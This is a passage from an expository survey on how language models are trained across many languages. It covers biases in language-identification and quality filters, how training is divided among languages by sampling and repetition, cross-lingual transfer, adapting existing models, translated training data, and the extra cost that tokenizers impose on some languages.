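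Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), which announces the same dataset, gives examples of the errors. One language identifier labelled an English citation about the names of Nigerian states as Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana. A list of French terms for rating a guest house was labelled as Maltese.

Language identification errors do the most damage to small languages, because a web crawl has far more text in other languages that can be mislabelled as the small one. Across 1,351 languages, GlotLID wrongly assigned text to a given language 0.006% of the time on average. If that rate held for a language with 10,000 pages in a crawl with a billion pages in other languages, GlotLID would wrongly label 60,000 pages as that language. Even if it also found all 10,000 genuine pages, six in seven of the pages it collected would be in another language. A developer can require more certainty before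 accepting a page, but then loses more of the genuine ones.

The genuine pages are also an unrepresentative sample of the language. For most low-resource languages, the only labelled text for training a language identifier is religious, much of it from the Bible. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite evidence that GlotLID, a language identifier, consequently picks out religious pages when it sorts the web. A model trained on those pages would learn the language largely from scripture.

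English speakers are affected too if their English is far from the standard. Language identifiers do worse on social media posts and non-standard varieties, and C4 includes only pages that its identifier rated at least 99% likely to be English. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used an identifier to remove stray English from their dataset, but had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin and four other languages because it mistook too many genuine lines for English.

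Large language models do not yet solve this problem. On 76 well-covered languages, GPT-5 scored 91.8 and GlotLID scored 93.5, but on the full set of 1,351, GPT-5 scored 70.3 and GlotLID scored 90.0. Newer models may do better, but running any large language model over an entire crawl would cost far more than running a small classifier.

### Block lists

A developer can use a block list to remove every document that contains a forbidden word. C4's makers chose the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. This filter removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%.

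Dodge and colleagues sorted the documents by dialect, using a classifier trained on tweets and American census data, and compared how many the list removed from each group. It removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. It also removed many documents that mention sexual orientation. In a sample of removed documents, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Only about 31% of removed documents fell into clusters that were mostly sexual, and other clusters dealt with medicine, law and politics.

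The list accounts for little of the scarcity of African American English, however. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, measured C4 with and without it, using the same classifier. The dialect made up only 0.11% of documents even before the list was applied, and 0.07% afterwards. The formula for shares also gives 0.07%, because Dodge and colleagues' removal rate means that $r_k$ is 0.58, against about 0.92 for all documents.

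Some collections more recent than C4 contain a larger share of the dialect, but the share is tiny in all of them. Deas and colleagues examined 12 collections and found the dialect in 0.12% of documents in Dolma, which researchers used to train the first OLMo model, and in 0.03% of a sample of FineWeb. The share was highest, at 0.18%, in RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering, and lowest, at 0.0009%, in FineWeb-Edu, whose developers kept only text that a classifier rated as educational.

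All these figures depend on a classifier that makes many mistakes. Three native speakers checked 1,054 texts from C4 that it had flagged as African American English. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the remaining texts were lists of search terms or of rappers' names. The true share of the dialect may therefore be lower than the reported one, and the 42% removal rate partly reflects pages that the classifier mislabelled as African American English.

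### Classifiers for quality

Block lists catch words, but much of the web is unwanted for other reasons: it consists of menus, privacy notices, spam or fragments of code. Developers therefore train a classifier to recognise good text, and to do that they need examples. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, a model from 2020, learned to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random pages of Common Crawl. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from the published description. It is a logistic regression, which gives a document the score

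$$P(\text{high quality}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_i w_i x_i)}}.$$

Each $x_i$ records how often a particular word or short phrase occurs in the document, and training sets the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ so that the reference texts score high and random pages score low. A document therefore scores well if its vocabulary resembles that of the reference texts, whether or not it is true, clear or useful.

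To find out whose writing the filter favours, Gururangan and colleagues ran it on articles from American high school newspapers and matched the schools to census data. The filter gave higher scores to papers from larger schools and from places that were richer, more urban and better educated. Each effect was modest. In a regression on 968 schools, doubling local home values or quadrupling the number of pupils went with a one-percentage-point rise in the average score. The predicted difference between an entirely rural county and an entirely urban one was 7 points. Together the factors explained about 14% of the variation between schools.

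Topic mattered far more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and writing in the first or second person subtracted 5. This suggests that the social differences could arise without anyone intending them, since a pupil who writes a short personal piece about a local holiday will score lower than one who writes a long analysis of national politics.

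The filter's scores did not match other ideas of quality. News articles from unreliable outlets scored about as well as those from reliable ones. In essays from an English test for foreign students, the examiners' marks had little effect on the filter's scores, but essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored 67 points higher than those on the reference question. Prize-winning poetry and drama scored below amateur fan fiction.

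Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer filters, including classifiers for language, toxicity and quality. They compared web texts that the dialect classifier confidently identified as African American English with an equal number that it identified as white mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the African American English texts lower scores on average. The white mainstream English texts were about one and a half times as long, so some of the difference may arise because the filters score longer texts higher. Still, the direction of the result is consistent across filters that work in quite different ways.

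### The case for filtering

Researchers generally agree that a web crawl needs filtering before it is used for training. C4 began as 1.4 trillion words and punctuation marks of English web text, which the cleaning steps other than the block list reduced to 198 billion. The discarded material included placeholder text, lines without a full stop and documents of fewer than five sentences. Islam and Zaman cite earlier experiments in which removing duplicates made models less likely to repeat passages word for word and reduced the overlap between training text and test questions.

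Even the block list seems to have done some of what its makers intended, though the evidence is weak. The speakers in Deas and colleagues' study judged more of the texts inappropriate or stereotyping in the version of C4 without the block list, but they hardly agreed with one another on either judgement. Aggressive filtering can also make a model worse at its tasks, as it did in an experiment with the GPT-3 filter that Gururangan and colleagues cite.

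Filters that suit one language can fail in another. C4's rule of removing lines that don't end in a punctuation mark would delete most Thai text, because Thai writers don't normally put a mark at the end of a sentence. A rule that counts words by the spaces between them doesn't work for Chinese or Japanese. These failures are a reason to design filters separately for each language.

Results for Japanese are some evidence that the effort is worthwhile. Takase and Honda tested Sarashina2.2, a model with 3 billion weights whose developers chose a training mix that was an estimated 21% Japanese. On two of three tests of knowledge about Japan, it beat an instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 with ten times as many weights. The comparison does not separate the effect of careful selection from the effect of the amount of Japanese text, so it is clearer evidence for investing in a language than for any particular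 filter. Specialised tools do not always perform better. On African languages, AfroLID, a language identifier built only for those languages, scored 71.8, while GlotLID scored 88.7.

### What to record and inspect

Dodge and colleagues recommend documenting a web collection at three levels: where the pages came from and when, what the text contains, and what the filters removed. Developers most often neglect the removed text, though it is the only direct evidence of a bad filter. Nobody could have calculated the 42% without it. Keeping a random sample of what each filter rejects takes little storage and is enough to estimate $r_k$ for every language and for any dialect that a classifier can recognise.

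Developers should at least publish a table of each language's share of the text before and after each processing step. They should count tokens as well as documents, because models train on tokens and documents differ in length. They should also test the language identifier on web text as well as clean translations, and have speakers of each language read some of the text it accepts. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues read about 100 lines for each language label in their dataset. Three labels, including Swedish, had only one or two lines each, and none of those lines were in the right language.

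Islam and Zaman add that when a developer reports the training mix for one model and says nothing about it for the next, readers cannot tell whether the mix stayed the same. The developer could resolve this with one sentence stating which earlier descriptions still apply.

For dialects, counting is not enough, because loosening the filters would bring back the wrong text. Speakers judged that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found features of African American English were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those did not look human-written, and others were corporate accounts imitating the dialect to sell something. About 12% of the documents that the classifier flagged shared long phrases with hip hop lyrics. Most of the 16 filters scored transcripts of ordinary conversation higher than lyrics or tweets, but such transcripts are scarce online, so a developer who wants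 a model to understand how people speak would have to collect them deliberately. Deas and colleagues warn that doing so without the speakers' consent and involvement could expose private information. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answer in mainstream English, so those users may well want a system that understands their dialect without imitating it.

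## Dividing the training among languages

After filtering the text, a developer must decide how much of the training to give each language. If the developer samples in proportion to the available text, a language with 1% of the text gets 1% of the training. Equal shares would help languages with little text far more, but the model might then train on the same text hundreds of times.

The traditional compromise is temperature sampling. If $q_k$ is the natural share of language $k$, its share of the training becomes

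$$p_k = \frac{q_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

A temperature $\tau$ of 1 leaves the shares as they are, and higher temperatures bring them closer together. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) used 3.3. Suppose 90% of a developer's tokens are in English, 9% in a second language and 1% in a third. Raising 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 to the power 1/3.3 gives about 0.97, 0.48 and 0.25. Dividing each by their sum gives training shares of 57%, 28% and 15%.

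In a training run of 100 billion tokens, about 15 billion then come from the third language. Only 1 billion tokens of text exist in that language, so the model is trained on the same text about 15 times, while more than a third of the English text goes unused.

*UniMax* (2023) instead proposes dividing the training as evenly as possible while capping the number of passes through any language's text. With a cap of four passes, the third language in the example gets 4% of the training, the second gets 36% and English gets the remaining 60%. UniMax did better than temperature sampling in its developers' tests, which are now old. It worked best with no repetition, though the difference was small, and in a long training run a ban on repetition would leave the smallest languages with almost no share.

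### What repetition costs

A model learns nearly as much from the first few passes through a text as from new text. It learns less from later passes, and eventually it memorises the text and gets worse at predicting anything else in that language. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which four passes were almost as good as new text, gains continued to about 16 passes, and there were no further gains by 40. But that study repeated the whole training set. In a multilingual run, only text in the smaller languages is repeated, and the model keeps seeing new text in the larger ones.

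Sedova and colleagues tested such mixtures in more than 2,000 training runs, for example by combining a limited amount of German with unlimited English. The best number of passes rose with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20. French and Swahili gave similar results. To describe the diminishing returns, they treat $D$ tokens of scarce text, seen $r$ times, as worth

$$D\left[1 + r_1\left(1-e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)\right]$$

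tokens of new text, where $r_1$ is a constant estimated from the experiments. If $r_1$ were 10, 15 passes would be worth about 8.5 times the original text, and no number of passes could be worth more than 11 times.

The 15 passes in the example are therefore near the top of the useful range. They may be too many for a commercial model, because the best number of passes fell as models grew, and the largest model in these experiments had only 805 million weights. Larger models still learned more from the same scarce text if training stopped in time.

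Developers can also reduce repetition by filtering less strictly. Sedova and colleagues ranked English web pages by quality and used the best ones to stand in for scarce text. After 30 billion tokens of training, repeating the top 1% gave a loss of 2.80, while using the next 9% gave a lower loss of 2.33. If the same holds for low-resource languages, a developer who keeps only the best few Swahili pages and repeats them will get a worse model than one who filters less strictly.

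### Whether more English harms other languages

Foroutan and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion weights on 30 languages, varying the share of English from 0% to 100%. In one set of runs, they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, so adding English meant removing the same amount of text in other languages. In the other, they kept 90 billion tokens of non-English text and added English to it, for a total of up to 225 billion tokens.

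When the total amount of training was fixed, the average loss in the other languages stayed fairly stable until English reached about 40%, then rose. When the amount of non-English text was fixed instead, English could make up 60% of the training with little or no effect on the other languages. The pattern was the same for both model sizes.

The other languages are therefore harmed by losing text, and adding English does little harm in itself. At 60% English, the other 29 languages shared 40 billion tokens in the first design and 90 billion in the second. But the second design reaches 60% by making the training run two and a half times as long as one without English. A developer with a fixed budget is in the situation of the first design, where more English means less text in the other languages.

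Benchmark scores in the other languages did not fall even when English took up more than 50% of a fixed amount of training. However, benchmarks are imprecise for models this small. In a related experiment by the same researchers, the scores had a margin of error of almost two points, which could hide a modest loss.

Changing the order of the languages did not help either. Foroutan and colleagues tried starting with English alone, or with English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian, before adding the rest. The model temporarily got worse at the earlier languages whenever new ones were added. By the end of training, the average loss on the languages added last was about the same whatever the order. The model did better in English when English came first, but only because those runs contained more English.

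### Adding more languages

Other languages compete with one another as well as with English. In 2020, researchers described a "curse of multilinguality": as a model of fixed size is trained on more languages, low-resource languages gain at first, but performance eventually falls in all of them. Later experiments supported this, though some used models with only 45 million weights.

Foroutan and colleagues tested for the curse of multilinguality in models with 3 billion weights. They kept English at 40 billion of the 100 billion training tokens and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages kept their natural shares of the data, English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. With temperature sampling, it rose from 2.675 to 2.707, an increase of about 3% in perplexity.

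The result for natural shares is only weakly reassuring, because the researchers added languages in order of how much text they had. The later ones brought very little, and a language that takes up almost none of the training can hardly harm the others. It probably doesn't gain much either. With temperature sampling, which gives those languages a larger share, going from 25 to 400 languages raised the loss in other languages by up to about 0.1. The loss still rose, but by less, when the researchers protected the existing languages' text. They attribute the rise to the model's limited capacity and to the poor quality of the text in the smallest languages, which temperature sampling repeats many times.

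Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the cost of extra languages more directly. They carried out 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion weights, and used some of them to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of text. For a model with $N$ weights, trained on $K$ languages with $T$ tokens of each, they estimated the loss in one language as

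$$L = L_0 + \frac{a\,K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{K^{0.04}\,T^{\beta}}.$$

$L_0$ is the loss that no amount of training can remove, and $a$, $b$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the runs. The second term is the loss due to limited capacity and the third is the loss due to limited text. Quadrupling the number of languages raises the capacity term by about 16%, because more languages share the same weights, and lowers the text term by about 5%, because what the model learns from one language helps it with others.

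A developer who quadrupled the number of languages would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total to keep the loss in each language constant. Each language would then need 32% less text than before. Training would take about 3.8 times as much computation, an increase nearly proportional to the number of languages. These estimates assume that every language gets an equal share and that no text repeats, which is unrealistic for most small languages.

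Many recent models use a mixture of experts, which contains many sub-networks but uses only a few for each token. This lets the model store more without doing much more computation. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on 12 and 200 languages, with the same number of tokens in each of the original 12. In ordinary models, the extra languages raised the loss in those 12 by an average of 0.080. With 32 experts, the rise was 0.014, or 83% smaller. Repeating part of the experiment with different random seeds gave reductions of 66% to 84%. The extra experts still take up memory, which makes the model more expensive to run.

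In the largest models, adding the extra languages improved performance on the original 12 early in training but reduced it later. A likely reason is that a model that has seen little text benefits from text in any language, whereas a well-trained model has less spare capacity.

*Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that process pictures of text instead of tokens, so the pattern does not depend on having a tokenizer. Adding languages lowered scores in the original four, although each of the four got as much training as before. A larger model more than made up for the loss.

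Studies disagree about the curse of multilinguality mostly because they test it under different conditions. Adding languages harms small models more, and the models in Dag and colleagues' main experiment used at most 590 million weights per token, compared with 3 billion in Foroutan and colleagues' model. A fixed total budget also makes new languages look more harmful, because the existing languages get less text. The sampling method also affects how much noisy text is used in training. When Foroutan and colleagues used temperature sampling and kept the existing languages' text constant, they also found some harm, so their results are compatible with those of Dag and colleagues.

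A good average can also hide harm to individual languages here. Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 languages to 200 and increased the computation until the average loss across the original 50 had returned to its earlier level. This took 1.92 times the original computation, and 32 of the 50 languages were still worse off than before. One configuration that left none of them worse off used 2.32 times the original computation. A developer who reports only the average could use the smaller amount, and only speakers of the 32 languages would notice the difference.

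### Which languages help each other

Cross-lingual transfer is improvement in one language that comes from training on another. To measure it, Longpre and colleagues compared a model trained on one language with a same-sized model trained equally on that language and a second one. They recorded how many tokens the bilingual model needed to reach the same loss. If it needed twice as many in total, the second language had neither helped nor hurt, and the score was zero. They measured 80 pairs of languages directly and estimated the rest.

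English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. But even a top-five partner does not necessarily help. Partners hurt performance on average, with a mean score of −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for other pairs. Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner. When one language helped another, the reverse was not reliably true, except among close relatives such as French and Spanish.

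Longpre and colleagues suggest that a shared script helps because the languages share tokens. Results from the pixel models, which have no tokens, fit that explanation, because adding languages in a familiar script did at least as much harm as adding languages in new scripts.

Foroutan and colleagues tested whether adding a large related language to the training helps smaller languages more than adding English. They trained models on Slavic languages, and on languages written in Cyrillic, with a large amount of English or Russian. English and Russian worked about equally well until either took up more than half of the training. From 60% upwards, when the smaller languages had little text of their own, Russian was slightly better. Combining English and Russian worked best.

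Knowledge of particular facts seems to transfer poorly between languages. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers continued training an English model on Persian text after removing from it every mention of the people and things covered by the test. When the wrong answers were also hard to rule out, there was very little sign that facts learned in English had carried over to Persian. This is a hard case for transfer, because the two languages share neither a script nor much vocabulary. But it suggests that Persian speakers cannot count on benefiting from everything a model learned in English.

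Developers may be able to improve transfer between languages by changing the training text. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) reports that replacing individual words in the high-resource text improved results in the language with little text and made training up to twice as fast. This takes little work and doesn't require any new writing in the language with little text.

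### Better text instead of more text

DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, argues that the curse of multilinguality is largely caused by poor text. In *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026), its researchers trained models with 3 billion weights on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. They then replaced ordinary web text with text the company had filtered, selected and rewritten.

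Better English text raised scores in all of the 13 other languages except Bengali. The average relative gain was 3.9%, so a score of 40% would rise to about 41.6%. Spanish, French and German gained about twice as much as Hindi and Arabic. Improving the text in the other language as well brought the average gain to 16.9%, which would raise a score of 40% to about 47%. It also raised English scores by 1.2%.

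An earlier study, *Training Bilingual LMs with Data Constraints in the Targeted Language* (Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2024), found narrower benefits. It trained models on only 250 million tokens in the target language and used English for the other 95% of the training. A better English collection raised English scores by up to 9% and German scores by about 2%. It also helped in French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, but not in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. For Japanese, Chinese text was more useful than English.

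Those three languages did gain in DatologyAI's experiments. The amount of text may explain the difference, since DatologyAI's models trained on 30 billion tokens in the target language. Perhaps a model needs to learn a distant language reasonably well before better English text can help. Seto and colleagues also found that results in the target language stopped improving, however much English they used, unless they added more text in the target language.

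DatologyAI then used its methods to build a collection of 20 trillion tokens and trained models with 3 and 8 billion weights on a sample of 1 trillion of them. Text in the 13 languages made up 5% of the training data at first, then 10% and finally 20%, or 7.75% overall. The models performed about as well in those languages as open models trained with 4 to 10 times as much computation.

In this case, a share below 8% amounted to 77.5 billion tokens, more than the non-English text in Foroutan and colleagues' 100-billion-token runs with 40% English. A language's share therefore predicts little about performance unless the length of the run and the quality of the text are also known. A developer can't defend a small share by citing DatologyAI's results unless they have put similar work into each language.

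DatologyAI tested its own product and has a commercial interest in concluding that curation solves the problem. Its controlled experiments also had only two languages each, so they cannot show what happens when hundreds share a model. All 13 languages have at least 25 billion tokens in FineWeb2, the public web collection that DatologyAI started from, which is far more than most of the world's languages have. The evidence is convincing that better text helps, but not that it removes the need for capacity, because Dag and colleagues found that capacity mattered even when the text stayed the same.

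### Adapting an existing model

Speakers of a language with a small share of the training data can wait for general models to improve, or someone can build a model for them. Developers usually do this through continued pretraining, which means training a finished model further on text in the target language. They can also train a model from scratch on a mixture that contains much more of that language.

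Takase and Honda compared the two for Japanese. This selection of their results covers mathematics problems translated into Japanese and two sets of questions about Japan, NIILC and JAQKET:

| Model | Mathematics in Japanese | NIILC | JAQKET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 | 30.7 | 27.5 |
| Swallow 8B, adapted from it | 60.0 | 58.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 76.0 | 26.8 | 49.9 |
| ABEJA 32B, adapted from it | 32.8 | 42.5 | 70.5 |
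| ELYZA 32B, adapted from it | 69.2 | 36.2 | 61.7 |
| Sarashina2.2 3B, from scratch | 60.4 | 52.0 | 68.2 |
| LLM-jp-3.1 13B, from scratch | 66.0 | 51.2 | 69.4 |

Continued pretraining greatly improved these models' knowledge of Japan, but it can damage other abilities. ABEJA's score in Japanese mathematics fell by more than half. Its English mathematics improved slightly, so the problem may be how it answers Japanese questions rather than its reasoning. ELYZA got worse at mathematics in both languages, and its English score fell from 87.2 to 61.6.

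Takase and Honda also estimated how much computation each developer had used by multiplying the number of weights by the number of training tokens. Scores on questions about Japan rose with the logarithm of the computation used on Japanese text, whether the model was trained from scratch or through continued pretraining. They conclude that continued pretraining has no advantage in computation over training from scratch. The estimate is rough, because they compared finished models from different developers, and computation explained only 57% of the variation in scores.

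For most developers, though, continued pretraining is still cheaper. General abilities such as mathematics can come from training in any language, and a free model already includes most of that training. Takase and Honda's result means that knowledge of Japan requires the same amount of training in Japanese whether developers start from an existing model or from scratch. For Portuguese, *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports large gains from a modest amount of continued pretraining. *Curió-Edu 7B* (2025) describes a similar project that started from Llama 2, whose training text was only 0.05% Portuguese. In that project, training on a filtered Portuguese collection cost a fifth as much as training on the full one.

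Longpre and colleagues compared starting from a multilingual model with training from scratch, using models with 2 billion weights. Starting from the multilingual model gave a lower loss in the target language when training ran for fewer than 144 billion tokens. Training from scratch was better above 283 billion, and between those figures the better option depended on the language. These thresholds would change with a different starting model.

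By DatologyAI's count, FineWeb2 has about 1 trillion tokens of Russian but only 25 billion of Hindi. Four passes through the Hindi text would give 100 billion tokens, still short of 144 billion. Training from scratch is therefore realistic for Russian, while a developer working on Hindi would probably do better to adapt an existing model through continued pretraining. That method is of little use to speakers of languages with almost no text, and it keeps the starting model's tokenizer, which may suit the new language badly.

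### Training on translated text

Developers who lack text in a language can translate English into it. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) translated about 100 billion tokens of educational English web pages into nine languages, one sentence at a time, with a small translation model. They trained TransWebLLM, a model with 1.3 billion weights, on the result. Translation took at most 168 hours on one graphics processor for each language, which in total was less than the 8,366 processor-hours needed for training.

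The gains were largest in the languages with the least real text. TransWebLLM scored 44.4% on Swahili benchmarks and 38.7% on Welsh ones. Gemma, a Google model with twice as many weights, scored 40.2% and 32.3%. The two models were level on average across the nine languages. That Gemma model dates from 2024, but Wang and colleagues report similar results against Gemma 3 in the published version of the study.

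These scores probably overstate how well training on translated text works, because many of the benchmarks are translations from English. The model did much worse on tests written in the language itself. It got 65.1% on French grammar and vocabulary, below every other model in the comparison. On questions about everyday life in Indonesia, written by native speakers, it got 48.8%, about what guessing would give. Wang and colleagues then continued the training with 45 billion tokens of ordinary web text in all the languages, less than 3% of the total. The French score rose to 74.8% and the Indonesian score to 57.6%. Sailor2, a smaller model built for Southeast Asia, still did better in Indonesian, with 62.6%.

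Text originally written in the target language is therefore worth finding even when translated text is plentiful. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) points out that a translated collection keeps the subject matter of its source and lacks the names, idioms and local knowledge of the people who speak the target language. For example, a Welsh model trained on translated American text would learn a lot about American schools. The quality of the source text also matters. In DatologyAI's tests on Hindi, Bengali and Arabic, translating random English pages hardly helped, while translating good ones raised scores by 5.1%.

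Translation leaves out anyone whose language no translation system handles well. The translation models Wang and colleagues used cover 200 languages, far more than most chat models support but a small fraction of the languages people speak. Translation also does little for dialects, since a translation system normally produces the standard variety.

### National and regional models

Several companies and public projects now build models for one country or region. DatologyAI compared its own models with three of these: Sarvam-1 (Indian languages), Tri-7B (Korean, Japanese and Chinese) and SEA-LION (Southeast Asian languages). All three specialised models did better in their target languages than general models trained with similar amounts of computation. DatologyAI's models matched or beat Sarvam-1 and Tri-7B in those target languages without specialising in them, but the company was comparing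 itself with competitors, so the result needs independent confirmation.

Sarvam-1 and Tri-7B did much worse across all 13 languages than in the ones they were built for. That trade-off is reasonable for a customer-service system in Seoul, but less so for a migrant worker who needs Korean at work and Bengali at home, or for anyone who mixes languages in a single message.

A dedicated model also needs a sponsor and enough text. Korean and Japanese have large companies to sponsor such models, and Indonesian has more than 100 billion tokens in FineWeb2. If a language has a few million speakers, little text and no company or government programme to support a model, its speakers depend on the share of training that the developer of a general model gives their language.

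## Building the tokenizer

When a developer gives a language 1% of the training, that usually means 1% of the tokens, and the amount of text depends on the tokenizer. Developers normally build the tokenizer from a sample with about the same mix of languages as the model's training text.

Most developers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). The procedure starts with the smallest units of text and counts how often each adjacent pair occurs in the sample. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token, counts again, and repeats until the vocabulary (the list of all tokens) reaches a chosen size. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order.

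Suppose a sample contains only three words: "dog" 900 times, "newt" 150 times, and "mbwa", the Swahili word for dog, 100 times. The vocabulary has room for only five merges. The first merge creates "do", the second creates "dog", and the next three build "newt". "Dog" and "newt" are now single tokens, but "mbwa" is still four tokens, although Swahili speakers use the word far more often than English speakers use "newt".

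Real tokenizers have had the same problem. GPT-2's tokenizer, from 2019, had a single token for the string "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", probably because the string came from the software behind an online shop. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) found that the same tokenizer split the everyday Arabic word for "why" into five tokens, one per letter.

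Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, trained tokenizers on English and French parliamentary debates in varying proportions to measure how much the language mix matters. French text needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as the same text in English when the sample contained no French, and 1.17 times as many when the sample was 25% French. Going from 25% to 75% reduced the French token count by only another 2.3% and raised the English count by 3.8%. A modest share of French was enough here, but the 50,000-token vocabulary had to cover only two languages. A commercial tokenizer has to divide its vocabulary among dozens of languages and program code.

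### What a character costs in bytes

A tokenizer's smallest units are usually bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text. This lets it represent any character with only 256 basic tokens. But UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, uses one byte for an English letter, two for an Arabic letter and three for a Chinese character. Devanagari, the script of Hindi, takes three bytes per sign. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) points out that several signs may form what readers see as one written unit.

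The greeting "namaste" has seven letters and takes seven bytes in the Latin alphabet, but has six signs and takes 18 bytes in Devanagari. A tokenizer that starts from single bytes must join neighbours 17 times to turn the Devanagari version into one token, and six times for the Latin version.

A language whose characters take more bytes can still need fewer bytes per sentence. Each Chinese character carries a lot of meaning, so a Chinese text needs few of them. In one set of translated sentences, the average length was 124 bytes in Chinese, 159 in German and 356 in Bengali. *A Bit of a Problem* (2024) gives such comparisons for 1,155 languages.

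The number of bytes a script uses per character, along with other features of the script, affects how many tokens a text needs even when the training sample is fair. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained tokenizers on the same content in languages with different scripts. The number of tokens per sentence still differed, even with the largest vocabulary they tried. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) reports differences even between tokenizers built for one language each, where languages did not have to share a vocabulary.

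### Token premiums and what they cost

The token premium of a language is the number of tokens it needs for some content, divided by the number English needs for the same content. If $T(x)$ is the number of tokens in sentence $x$, the premium of language $k$ over a set of translated sentences is

$$P_k = \frac{\sum_i T(x_i^{k})}{\sum_i T(x_i^{\text{English}})}.$$

A language with a premium of 3 needs three times as many tokens as English for the same content. Because providers charge by the token, a message that costs one cent in English costs three cents in that language. A context window (the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once) of 120,000 tokens holds only as much content as 40,000 tokens of English. Answers take about three times as long to generate, since the model produces one token at a time. During pretraining, 3 billion tokens in the language cover as much content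 as 1 billion in English, so the language's share of the training tokens overstates how much the model can learn from it.

The difference in price between languages can be larger than the difference in token count. Google charges \$2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and \$4 for longer ones. Serval simulated a long session in which each request included the whole history and French needed 1.41 times as many tokens as English. The French session passed the threshold at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. Between those turns, each French request cost 2.8 times as much as the English one.

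Early measurements found very large premiums for some languages. Petrov and colleagues tested GPT-4's tokenizer and measured premiums of 1.48 for Portuguese, 1.60 for French, 3.04 for Arabic and 15.05 for Shan, a language of Myanmar. One Shan word for "you" took nine tokens. Ahia and colleagues found that Telugu and Georgian needed up to five times as many tokens as languages in Latin script. ChatGPT's context window was then only 4,096 tokens, and most Telugu and Amharic articles in one summarising test left no room for even one worked example. In most languages where examples did fit, they improved the results. Context windows are now much larger, so this problem has largely disappeared.

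Newer tokenizers have lowered many premiums. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, measured them for the languages of India. Sarvam is an Indian company that builds models for those languages:

| Language | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | DeepSeek V3 to V4.1 | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 2.81 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
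| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 3.07 | 1.47 |
| Punjabi | 7.92 | 2.62 | 4.48 | 1.54 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 5.58 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 6.44 | 1.81 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.95 | 1.78 |

OpenAI doubled its vocabulary from about 100,000 tokens to 200,000 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the Hindi premium fell by two-thirds. The premium for Santali, which has its own script, did not fall. The low figures for Sarvam suggest that the high premiums for Odia and Santali with other tokenizers result from developers' choices rather than unavoidable features of the languages. Mizo uses the Latin alphabet but still has a premium of about 1.8 or more with every tokenizer. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that smaller languages in Latin script generally do much better than those in other scripts, so Mizo still does comparatively well.

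Arimbur and colleagues also estimated the monthly cost of a customer-service bot handling 100,000 chats. With GPT-4o, the bot would cost about 57,000 rupees in English, 89,000 in Hindi and 284,000 in Odia. With Sarvam 105B, the Odia service would cost about 5,000 rupees, mainly because Sarvam charges far less per token. The estimate leaves out answer quality. It is also based on conversations entirely in the customer's language, so the cost gap between languages would be smaller for a bot with long fixed instructions in English.

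The choice of tokenizer also affects speakers of the same language differently. A tokenizer that suits the language's own script can be worse for people who type it in Latin letters, as many Indians do. With GPT-4's tokenizer, using Latin letters instead of the language's own script cuts the number of tokens by half or more for nearly all the South Asian languages tested. With GPT-4o's, it makes little difference for most of them. With the tokenizer of Sarvam-1, an earlier Sarvam model, it raises the number by 55% to 86% in nine of the languages.

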